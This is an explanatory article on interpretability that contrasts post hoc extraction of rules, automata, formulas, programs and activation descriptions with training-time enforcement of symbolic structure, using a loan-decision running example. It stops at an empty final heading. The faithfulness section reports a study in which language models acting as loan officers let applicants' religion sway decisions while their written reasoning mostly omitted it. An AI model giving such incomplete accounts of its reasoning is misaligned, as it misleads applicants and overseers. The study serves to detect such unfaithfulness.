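# Post hoc explanation versus training-time enforcement of symbolic representations in neural networks

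## What separates explaining a trained network from building symbols into it?

A neural network's behaviour comes from a large collection of adjustable numbers rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. People reason with symbols such as words, rules, named concepts and formulas. Researchers connect the two in two broad ways: they train a network freely and describe it in symbols afterwards, which is called post hoc explanation, or they make symbols a requirement of training. Both approaches produce something a person can read, but it may not describe the network accurately, and the network may not use it.

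### A network that decides on loans

A network that approves or refuses loans, for example, can learn from past applications and their outcomes. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses data of this kind from about 10,000 applications by homeowners for a line of credit. Each application consists of 23 numbers, such as the average age of the applicant's credit accounts, and a record of whether the applicant fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

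The basic unit of a network is a neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, write this as

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and σ is usually a curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A network stacks neurons in layers, and each layer's outputs serve as the next layer's inputs. The list of numbers that one layer holds while the network processes an application is an activation. Weights stay the same from one applicant to the next, while activations change with every applicant.

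Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For loan default, Chen and colleagues use

L = −y log ŷ − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)

where y is 1 for an applicant who defaulted and 0 for one who did not, and ŷ is the predicted probability of default. A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the applicant did default and 2.30 if the applicant repaid. Nothing in the formula mentions debt or income or reasons. Any arrangement of weights that lowers the loss will do, so a number in the middle of the trained network need not correspond to anything a loan officer has a word for.

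A symbolic representation is a discrete, combinable item that a person can read, such as a word, a rule, a named concept, a program or a formula. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of 273 studies, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) contrast these items with a neural network's knowledge, which is spread across the weights and never appears as an explicit fact. They also caution that symbolic form alone does not make something understandable, because a rule with enough conditions is as opaque as the weights.

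### Four ways to attach symbols to it

A lender who already has a loan network can look for a rule that imitates it. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) describes the usual method as training a simpler model, such as a decision tree, on the same inputs with the network's own predictions as the targets. The simpler model is called a surrogate, and its fidelity is the share of cases in which its output matches the network's. Because its targets are the network's predictions, the surrogate learns to reproduce the network's outputs, including its mistakes, rather than to predict what borrowers actually did.

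The lender could instead build the vocabulary into the network. Chen and colleagues sorted the 23 inputs into ten groups, among them Delinquency and Trade Open Time (how long the applicant has held credit accounts), and gave each group one unit in the middle of the network. A unit receives only its own group's inputs and outputs a probability of default. The final risk is

r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

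where the r's inside the bracket are the ten group scores. Training may not push any α below zero, so a worse score in one group can never lower the final risk. For one applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, the two largest contributions were 1.973 from Delinquency and 1.947 from Trade Open Time, and those figures are terms in the very sum that produced the answer. The network classified 73.8% of held-out cases correctly, against 73.1% for an ordinary two-layer network on the same preprocessed inputs, a gap smaller than the variation between test splits. On this dataset, then, the named layer cost nothing measurable. Still, 23 tidy columns of credit data are about the friendliest case one could ask for.

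The readable part could also be a plain English sentence. Engineers collect explanations that people have written for loan decisions and train a text generator to produce similar ones. The applicant sees the same sentence whether a separate model generates it for a finished network or the loan network itself learns to output a decision and a reason together.

The lender might instead give the application to a large language model, a network that generates text one small piece (a token) at a time, and require a reply in JSON, a text format with named fields, such as `{"decision": "refuse", "reason": "high debt relative to income"}`. Software can check the format to confirm that both fields are present, but this can't establish that the stated reason had anything to do with the refusal.

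### The dividing test and the grid

These four systems can look much alike in a demonstration, but they can be sorted by whether the symbolic requirement changed the weights of the network that the symbols describe. The result is a post hoc explanation if those weights did not change because of the requirement. Training-time enforcement changes the loss, the data or the architecture so that the network learns its weights under a symbolic requirement.

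Stan and colleagues give a formal version. An extraction method leaves the trained network f unchanged and returns a symbolic object whose behaviour approximates f. An injection method, in its standard form, trains the network on

L(θ) + λL_sym(θ; C)

where θ stands for the weights, L is the ordinary loss, C is a set of symbolic conditions, and L_sym measures how badly the network breaks them. The number λ sets the price of disobedience. Raising it buys compliance, and it costs accuracy when the conditions are wrong or incomplete. For the loan network, C might hold the rule that more missed payments never lower the predicted risk. A penalty of this kind only discourages violations. The constraint that Chen and colleagues placed on their weights makes such violations impossible.

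A post hoc description doesn't change the network, so if the loan network works in a way that no short rule captures, a short rule describing it will be inaccurate. Enforcement during training can bring the network closer to the description. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compared networks trained on named concepts with ordinary networks whose activations were read after training by probes, which are small classifiers trained to find a chosen property. The average correlation between predicted and true concept values was 0.84 for the networks trained on the concepts and 0.72 for the probes.

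A second question, independent of the test, is whether the network uses the symbols to compute its answer. One way to check is to change a symbol and let the computation continue. Lowering the Delinquency score lowers the final risk, because the score is a term in the sum, whereas deleting an extracted rule leaves the loan decision unchanged. Combining this question with the test gives a grid.

| | Symbols off the path to the answer | Symbols on the path to the answer |
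|---|---|---|
| **Symbolic requirement left the weights alone** | A rule extracted from the finished loan network; a separate explainer of that network | A JSON format that applies only during generation, with the reason field before the decision |
| **Symbolic requirement shaped the weights** | A written reason that the network learned to output alongside its decision; a training penalty for breaking a rule | A layer of named concepts through which every application must pass |

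Discussions of "built-in" symbols tend to skip the lower left cell. A penalty for breaking a rule affects the weights during training, but the rule is not part of the computation when the finished network scores an application. Similarly, a network with separate outputs for decision and reason could print a false reason for every applicant without changing any decision.

Language models easily fill the upper right cell. Each token they generate depends on the tokens before it, so a reason can affect the decision only if it comes first. Swapping the reason and decision fields in a JSON template therefore moves the system from one column to the other. Even a reason on the path to the decision may contribute nothing, because the model still has the whole application available when it generates the decision.

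### Hard cases

If the lender freezes the loan network and trains a second network to explain it, the method is still post hoc, even if the training loss is full of symbols, because only the explainer's weights change. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) explicitly allows a post hoc method to be an auxiliary model, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes post hoc methods as a separate explainer working on a pre-trained model. Natural-language autoencoders, which turn activations into text and rebuild the activations from that text, are also post hoc as long as the network under study stays frozen.

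A concept layer on top of a frozen network is harder to classify. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) kept all but the final step of trained image classifiers. For each concept, such as "stripes", they used 50 pairs of images to find a direction in the network's activations that separates images with the concept from images without it. They then scored each new image along these directions and trained a linear predictor to choose a class from the scores alone. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) takes a similar approach, drawing its concepts from the network's own representations and training a new linear layer at the end.

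The older layers pass the test for post hoc explanation because their weights never changed. But the answers now come from a predictor that was trained under a symbolic requirement and uses the concepts to make its predictions, so it is reasonable to call this a new network. On a task with 100 classes of photograph, the original classifier was right 70.1% of the time and the concept version 52.0%. The two must therefore disagree on at least 18% of images, so an explanation of the concept version cannot fully explain the original. Yuksekgonul and colleagues recovered most of the loss, reaching 68.0%, by adding a residual, a part of the prediction that bypasses the named concepts. This brings the new network's accuracy closer to the original's by making its predictions depend less on the concepts. The gap also depends on the task. For skin lesions, a version using eight medical concepts had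 a ranking score of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original.

Fine-tuning a network to follow symbolic rules counts as enforcement, even if it happens late, because it changes the weights. Suppose a lender trains a loan network for a year and then spends one afternoon training it to respect a list of rules. Any rule extracted the day before describes the network as it was before fine-tuning, so the lender has to extract it again or at least recheck it.

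A format that applies only during generation changes no weights, so it is not training-time enforcement. The usual technique, constrained decoding, blocks every token that would break the format. The format is not an explanation either. Only the text inside the reason field could be one, and that text comes from the same weights as before. If the lender had fine-tuned the model on thousands of correct JSON replies, the same reply would count as a product of training-time enforcement, even though it would look no different.

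### Faithfulness and plausibility

The grid classifies methods but doesn't establish whether to believe the symbols. To judge that, the field relies on the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out clearly. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what drives the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations. Its training rewards resemblance to what people would say, and nothing in that training ties the text to the model's computation. They also consider a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

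Human ratings of explanations therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because raters who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that usefulness does not measure it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what mattered to the model.

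An experimenter can separate the two properties by changing an input or an internal value and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If the stated reason for refusing a loan is high debt, lowering the debt should help the applicant. Changing something the explanation leaves out should make no systematic difference across many applications.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran the second kind of check on language models acting as loan officers. They made two versions of each of 2,500 synthetic applications, with the same finances but one different attribute, such as religious affiliation, and counted the pairs in which the decision flipped. If religion had no influence, the flips should favour each version about equally often. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, applicants with a minority religion won approval 3.7 percentage points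 more often, an imbalance that chance would produce about once in a million trials. Only 12.4% of the responses in flipped cases cited religion as a factor. In one pair, the model's written reasoning treated a debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and the same ratio as outweighed by good credit in the other.

Each of those written reasons would satisfy a reader who saw only one application. The experiment shows that they omitted a factor, though debt may well have influenced the decision too. The result also depends on how cleanly the two versions of an application differ. A language model wrote the variations, some of which combined names and religions in unlikely ways, and a quality check removed 42% of the candidate attributes. For the other six models, religion did not count as a hidden factor in loan decisions because their reasoning mentioned it too often.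 Further training on reasoning did not obviously help either. Arcuschin and colleagues found that their filter for openly cited factors removed 97.0% of candidates for QwQ-32B, which has such training, and 97.2% for a counterpart without it.

Fidelity is limited evidence that a surrogate reaches its answers the way the network does. A surrogate that matches the loan network on every past application might use account age where the network uses missed payments, if the two usually go together. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who treats fidelity as faithfulness assumes that two models with the same predictions reason the same way.

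Symbols placed on the path to the answer can still misdescribe what the network computes. Madsen and colleagues discuss attention, in which the network computes a weight for each position in a text and uses those weights to form its answer. In the classic design, earlier layers have already mixed information between positions, so a high weight on the position of "debt" may reflect information from elsewhere in the sentence, even though researchers read it as showing that the word "debt" mattered. Similarly, when a network assembles a readable program out of smaller networks, the small network behind a step named "filter" may do something other than filter. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any post hoc method.

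They also doubt that perfect faithfulness is attainable, since an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong on some inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given task or range of inputs. Six years later, there is still no agreed measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary between tasks and models.

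### How the literature draws the line

Zhang and colleagues divide methods into passive ones, which start from a trained network, and active ones, which change the architecture or the training process. In 2020 they found that most methods were passive. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) still uses this division and defines passive methods as those that do not alter the model. Other names for active methods include "ante-hoc", "intrinsic", "self-interpretable" and "explainable by design".

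Madsen and colleagues describe two camps. One holds that only models designed for explanation can be explained, and that such models need not perform worse. The other holds that ordinary networks can be explained, though with difficulty, and that general-purpose models will always have wider use. Industry has mostly sided with the second camp in practice, even for loan assessment, because lenders rarely have the staff to design custom networks, so they buy a model and think about explanations later. The resulting explanations can be confusing. Chen and colleagues describe a credit agency that could praise a customer for low credit use and warn the same customer about having too few accounts, leaving it unclear whether to borrow more or less.

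Stan and colleagues sort symbolic methods into three categories: extraction after training, injection during training, and hybrids, in which symbolic computation is part of how the network reaches its answer. Of their 273 studies, 79 use extraction, 71 use injection and 123 are hybrids. The hybrids roughly match the lower right cell of the grid, and much of the injection work matches the lower left.

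| Studies published | Extraction | Injection | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | 37 (37%) | 18 (18%) | 46 (46%) |
| 2023–June 2025 | 35 (24%) | 42 (29%) | 69 (47%) |

Stan and colleagues describe this as a turn from explaining black boxes towards explainability by design, with a marked move to hybrids. The percentages suggest a slightly different reading, because the hybrids' share barely changed and most of the share that extraction lost went to injection. Extraction did not decline in absolute terms either, given that the later period is half a year shorter. The counts are approximate because the review covers selected journals and conferences, its reviewers supplied 11 of the papers, and Stan and colleagues report misfiling at least one study near a category boundary.

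Their categories also differ in places from those the weight test would give. They classify constrained decoders as injection, as a restriction on architecture, although a decoder that only blocks tokens changes no weights. They classify natural-language explanations as extraction, although under the weight test a network that learned to write its own reasons would not belong there.

Both approaches can also be used on the same network. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) describes a cycle that starts with enforcement, when researchers translate existing knowledge into a network. They then train the network on examples, run it, and extract symbolic knowledge from it, which is post hoc explanation. For example, a lender could start from its written credit policy, train on repayment records, and then extract rules from the trained network.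 If those rules differ from the policy, either the training data overrode the policy or the extraction went wrong, and the lender cannot tell which from the rules alone.

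## How are rules and formulas extracted from a trained network?

A trained network can label any input an engineer makes up, with very little computation. Most extraction methods use this to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network. Early methods fitted decision trees and state machines. Newer ones also fit equations and short programs, often to the network's internal values rather than its outputs.

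### A decision tree grown by querying the network

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an early algorithm for extracting a decision tree from a trained network. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of tests. An ordinary tree learner chooses those tests using a fixed set of examples, so it may have only a handful left by the time it reaches the lower branches. TREPAN creates more examples by drawing random input values that satisfy every test on the path to the current node, then uses the network to label each one. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test. Because it draws each input value separately, some invented cases may combine values that no real case would.

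The tests have an "m-of-n" form, which a case passes if at least m of n conditions hold. For a loan network, a test might require at least two of the following: a recent missed payment, debt above half of income, and no account older than two years. TREPAN always expands the node with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the share of all cases that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. The product is the share of all cases that the tree gets wrong about the network at that node.

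A branch stops growing when queries show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the cases reaching it get the same label. The whole tree stops growing at a size the user sets, which was 15 tests in these experiments.

| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy of a tree trained on the data | Accuracy of the TREPAN tree | Fidelity of the TREPAN tree | Average tests in the TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
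| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than trees trained directly on the data, although the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. The extracted trees were also small, whereas the directly trained tree for protein-coding DNA had 155 tests. But the extracted promoter tree agreed with the true labels more often than with the network it was supposed to describe, so a tree can classify accurately and still describe its network only moderately well.

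TREPAN does not examine the network's internals, and Craven and Shavlik point out that it would work equally well on other kinds of classifiers. It outputs a tree, and trees and rule sets are still the most common kind of explanation in the literature that Stan and colleagues reviewed.

### What a fidelity score hides

Fidelity is an average, so it can be high overall but low for some groups of inputs. Suppose a tree agrees with a loan network on 95% of 10,000 applications and differs on the other 500. If 300 of those 500 come from a group of 600 applicants with short credit histories, fidelity for that group is 50%, no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no decision. For the other 9,400 applicants it is 97.9%. An applicant with a short credit history therefore has no reason to believe this tree's explanation, but could not tell that from the overall figure of 95%.

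Fidelity can also be misleading when one outcome is rare. If the network refuses 5% of applicants, a decision tree that approves everyone has 95% fidelity but explains none of the refusals.

The obvious fix is to add more tests to the tree. If the 600 applicants all arrived at one node, that node would have a value of 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03 in TREPAN's formula, and more tests there might remove most of the disagreement. But every added test makes the tree harder to read. Craven and Shavlik set a size limit for this reason, and they warn that some networks need very large trees to reach high fidelity. Limiting the tree to 15 tests therefore means accepting some errors, which is a problem for short post hoc explanations generally.

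### An automaton for a network that reads sequences

TREPAN needs a fixed list of inputs, but a recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state vector, after each symbol. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes such networks with finite automata. A finite automaton has a limited number of states, each of which either accepts or rejects the sequence read so far. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state. An automaton that checks whether a string has an even number of 1s, for instance, needs two states.

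The extraction uses L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from two kinds of query:

- A membership query asks whether the network accepts a given string. Running the network answers it.
- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string and, if not, for a string on which they differ.

Answering an equivalence query exactly would require checking infinitely many strings, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer. They divide the space of possible state vectors into regions and treat each region as a state of a rough automaton, which they compare with the one L* has built. When the two automata classify a string differently, they run the network on it. If the L* automaton was wrong, they return the string to L* as a counterexample. If the rough automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions. The procedure stops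 when the two automata agree or time runs out. Agreement does not guarantee that either one matches the network, and one run ended with a two-state automaton that was a poor match.

For seven standard small languages, Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds each. They then trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages, and 36 of the extractions recovered exactly the training language. An older method, which divides the state space into a fixed grid, often produced more than 60,000 states on networks of this kind and still had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

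The counterexamples may be more useful than the automata. One network was trained to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But the extraction failed. The last complete automaton it produced had 134 states and was barely better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent.

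### An equation for a network's internal messages

Scientists usually want an equation. Symbolic regression searches for one by combining variables, constants and operations such as + and ×. It typically uses a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate formulas and favours short, accurate ones. The search becomes impractical when there are many inputs. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, avoided this problem by fitting formulas to separate parts of a network.

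Their network predicts how particles move. One part takes two particles and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up all the messages arriving at a particle, and another part turns the sum into that particle's acceleration. This resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which the forces from all the other particles add up to a net force. If each part had a billion candidate formulas, searching for both together would mean checking 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching for them separately would mean checking two billion formulas.

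Here the researcher queries the message function rather than the whole network. Cranmer and colleagues recorded its inputs (masses, charges, positions and distances) together with the message number that varied most, and fitted formulas to that number. A longer formula can nearly always fit slightly better, so the search has no natural end. They kept the best formula at each size and chose the one with the largest value of

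−Δ log(error) / Δ size

which is the proportional drop in error per unit of added size.

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, repeated the experiment with a fixed budget of 7,000 search rounds and a maximum size of 25. For a force that weakens with the square of distance, their search produced this list, shown here without constant multipliers and offsets and with scores worked out from the errors:

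| Size | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Δx / r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m₂Δx / r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m₂(Δx + Δy) / r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The selected formula, of size 18, has the right form. Dividing Δx by r gives a direction, and dividing again by r² gives the inverse-square law. The formula omits m₁, the mass of the receiving particle. Tan and colleagues explain that the message function can learn accelerations just as well as forces, and m₁ cancels in an acceleration. Labelling the message "force" would therefore be wrong, however well the formula fitted.

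### The constraint that came before the equation

The extraction worked because of how Cranmer and colleagues had trained the network. They compared a version whose messages had 100 numbers with one whose messages had only as many numbers as the space had dimensions, two or three. Another version kept the 100 numbers but added a penalty to the loss,

L = prediction error + 0.01 × average size of the messages

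with a further small penalty on the weights in every version. The penalty on messages pushes most of the numbers in them towards zero.

They then checked how much of the variation in the messages the true forces could account for. Across eight simulations, the share was at most 3.6% for the unconstrained network and at least 94.7% for the network with short messages. For the network trained with the penalty, it was at least 97.7% in six simulations and almost zero in the two with electric charges. But the unconstrained network predicted motion about as well as the others. For springs in two dimensions, its error was 0.047, compared with 0.046 with short messages and 0.045 with the penalty.

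If the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, the function that turns summed messages into net force must be linear. When messages and forces have the same number of dimensions, that function can have an inverse, and if it does, each message is a linear transformation of the true force. When each message has 100 numbers, there is no such inverse, so very different messages can produce the same motion.

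The formula is still a post hoc explanation, but of a network that a training-time constraint had already made easier to read. The constraint only limited how much the messages could hold and included nothing about forces. It isn't strictly necessary, since Tan and colleagues recovered roughly the right form for four of eight message components without it, though some were incomplete. With short messages, they did so for all eight. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Vafa and colleagues in which transformers (the kind of network behind large language models) predicted planetary motion accurately, but formulas fitted to those predictions gave force laws that varied from sample to sample and were not Newton's.

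Cranmer and colleagues also applied the method to a problem where the correct formula was unknown. They trained a network to predict how dense a clump of dark matter is from the clumps around it, and extracted a new formula with an average error of 0.0882, against 0.121 for one that scientists had designed by hand. In a further test, they hid the densest 20% of clumps during training. On the hidden clumps, the network's error was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.0892. They had also refitted the formula's constants to the simulation data rather than to the network. The formula is a better model of dark matter, but it describes the network poorly for dense clumps, since a formula that copied the network would have copied its errors too.

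### Programs recovered from networks

Recent work tries to recover whole programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate the weights of small, ordinarily trained transformers into a programming language whose commands mirror a transformer's operations, such as selecting earlier positions and averaging their contents. The translation is exact if a normalising step in the network behaves linearly, but the resulting program can be enormous. To simplify it, they remove connections that barely affect the output and, where they can, replace tables of learned numbers with simple named operations. The procedure returns the shortest program that matches the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

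For a network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three, which count the characters and output the most frequent one.

Whether a short program can be extracted depends on what the network learned. Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. Among networks trained on formal languages, they recovered programs from nine of the 14 that still worked on the longer strings and from none of the three that did not. They take a failure to recover a program as evidence that the network contains no short one. That is plausible, but the method can also fail because of its own limitations, as it did on one bracket-matching network whose normalising step was not close enough to linear.

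A transformer can also be trained to make extraction easier. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) gradually force each attention unit to copy a single earlier value and restrict each arithmetic unit to two inputs. They identify the copying patterns with statistical tests and fit formulas to the arithmetic. The resulting Python programs scored 100% on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, but only 2% on a task about motion in a magnetic field. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules the formula search could not express, which favoured their method.

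In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write a small network's weights directly, without training it. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had two language models translate Astra's network for the game Breakout into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both showed that the network ignores the bricks.

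But this network was already close to being a program, with only 815 of its 20,486 weights nonzero, whereas ordinary training leaves nearly all weights nonzero. When Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of networks trained on three new games, it recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but described the hitting action as one the player avoids.

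### Why matching outputs is not enough

Zhang and colleagues got the same answers from two different computations. They first trained their transformer to output the larger of the last two numbers in a sequence, and it learned to compute

xₜ₋₁ + max(0, xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the latest number and xₜ₋₁ the one before it. When they removed the arithmetic units and trained again, an attention unit found the larger number and copied it. A surrogate fitted to outputs alone would be the same for both networks, so as an account of the steps it would be wrong about at least one of them.

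Formulas can mislead in the same way. Tan and colleagues fitted one to the answers that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, gave when multiplying three-digit numbers. The search selected

x₁ × (x₀ + 1 / (1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

which amounts to correct multiplication plus a small error. It is a fair summary of the answers, but it gives no reason to think that the model computes a sine. The sine appears because the search was free to use one and it happened to fit the errors.

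Evidence about the steps a network takes has to come from inside the network. Huang and colleagues' programs provide some evidence of this kind, because every remaining line corresponds to a path through the original weights, and removing the other paths made little difference to the output. TREPAN's trees don't, however closely their answers match the network's. But removing paths shows only that the remaining ones are enough to reproduce most of the network's answers, and at the 90% threshold a program can still give a different answer from the network on one input in ten.

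## How are a network's internal activations put into words?

Researchers have so far extracted short programs mostly from small networks. A large language model produces an activation at every layer for every token it reads, and in Gemma-2-2B, one of Google's smaller models, each activation is a list of 2,304 numbers. Researchers usually try to describe what such a list contains in words rather than as an algorithm. Older methods attach single labels, while newer ones produce whole paragraphs, which are easier to read but harder to check.

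### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A researcher can test whether activations encode which language a text is in by collecting activations from English and French passages and fitting a probe, usually a weighted sum of the activation values, that separates the two groups. If the probe sorts new passages correctly, the language can be read from the activations, although the network may not use that information. A probe can only find a property that someone thought to look for and had labelled examples of.

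A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of features,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is a fixed direction (a list of numbers as long as the activation) and each z is the strength of that feature in this activation. The autoencoder learns the directions, and a rule for computing the strengths, by reducing

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

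where x̂ is the sum above. The second term pushes most of the strengths to zero, so that a few features account for each activation. There are usually far more features than numbers in the activation, because researchers suspect that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting directions overlap. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728.

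The loss does not require features to have names, so Korznikov and colleagues had a language model read up to 15 passages that most strongly activated a feature and write a short label for it, such as "sentiment terms". A second copy of the model then used the label to guess which of 100 new passages would activate the feature. The share of correct guesses is the feature's interpretability score. A label can score well even if it names something that only tends to accompany what actually activates the feature.

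### Partly random features

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good scores show that an autoencoder has found features the network really has. They trained ordinary autoencoders and versions with some parts held at or near random values, then compared them on four standard measures.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
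| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy at detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random autoencoder that came closest started each direction at random and let it turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in 2,304 dimensions. When the random directions were completely frozen, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6, so training the directions does help. But an autoencoder that was free to find the network's features gets nearly the same standard scores as one that had to stay near a random starting point. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the scores rather than of sparse autoencoders.

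They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. When some features were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, while reconstructing 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. All four mainly found the common features.

Features can also change with the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token autoencoder, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A researcher who finds a "deception" feature in one autoencoder may therefore not find it in another. A feature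 with a convincing label may also have little effect on the output. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) removed fifteen features that tracked particular names in a small language model, and the model still got 98% of the test prompts right.

### Asking questions about an activation

A language model can describe an activation in sentences if it learns to accept activations as input. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. These models, called activation oracles, learn from questions with known answers. For example, a hidden instruction might tell an assistant to steer the conversation towards quantum mechanics, and the oracle has to work out the topic from the assistant's activations. The oracles are also trained to do simple classification tasks and to predict the text around an activation.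 In one demonstration, an oracle revealed a word that a model was concealing.

This training depends on researchers already knowing what the activations contain. The question can also give away the answer, or at least suggest a plausible one. When asked about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle can also rebuild the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. Its answer may then be correct but add nothing to what the input already showed.

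### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without the questions. The method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, leaves the model under study frozen and trains two modified copies of it. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt list of numbers is close to the original, the text must have carried information about the activation.

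A language model converts every token into a list of numbers before processing it. The verbalizer's prompt contains one special token, and the activation replaces that token's list. The verbalizer then writes a description made up of four or five short snippets. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear formula converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

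Training reduces the reconstruction loss

L = E‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where h is the activation scaled to length 1, z is the description, ĥ(z) is the reconstructor's estimate, and E is an average over many activations and descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

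An unmodified copy of the model outputs nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a token, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarised the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This brought the variance explained to 0.3–0.4. The descriptions therefore start out as Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about which features another model needs for prediction.

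The next stage uses reinforcement learning because there are no correct descriptions for the verbalizer to copy. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when the reconstructor's estimate from its description is closer to the original activation, and training makes high-reward descriptions more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its style after the warm start. By the end of training, the variance explained had risen to 0.6–0.8.

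The method takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing a single activation takes about 500 tokens, so researchers can only read descriptions for selected parts of a long transcript.

### Changing the words to change the output

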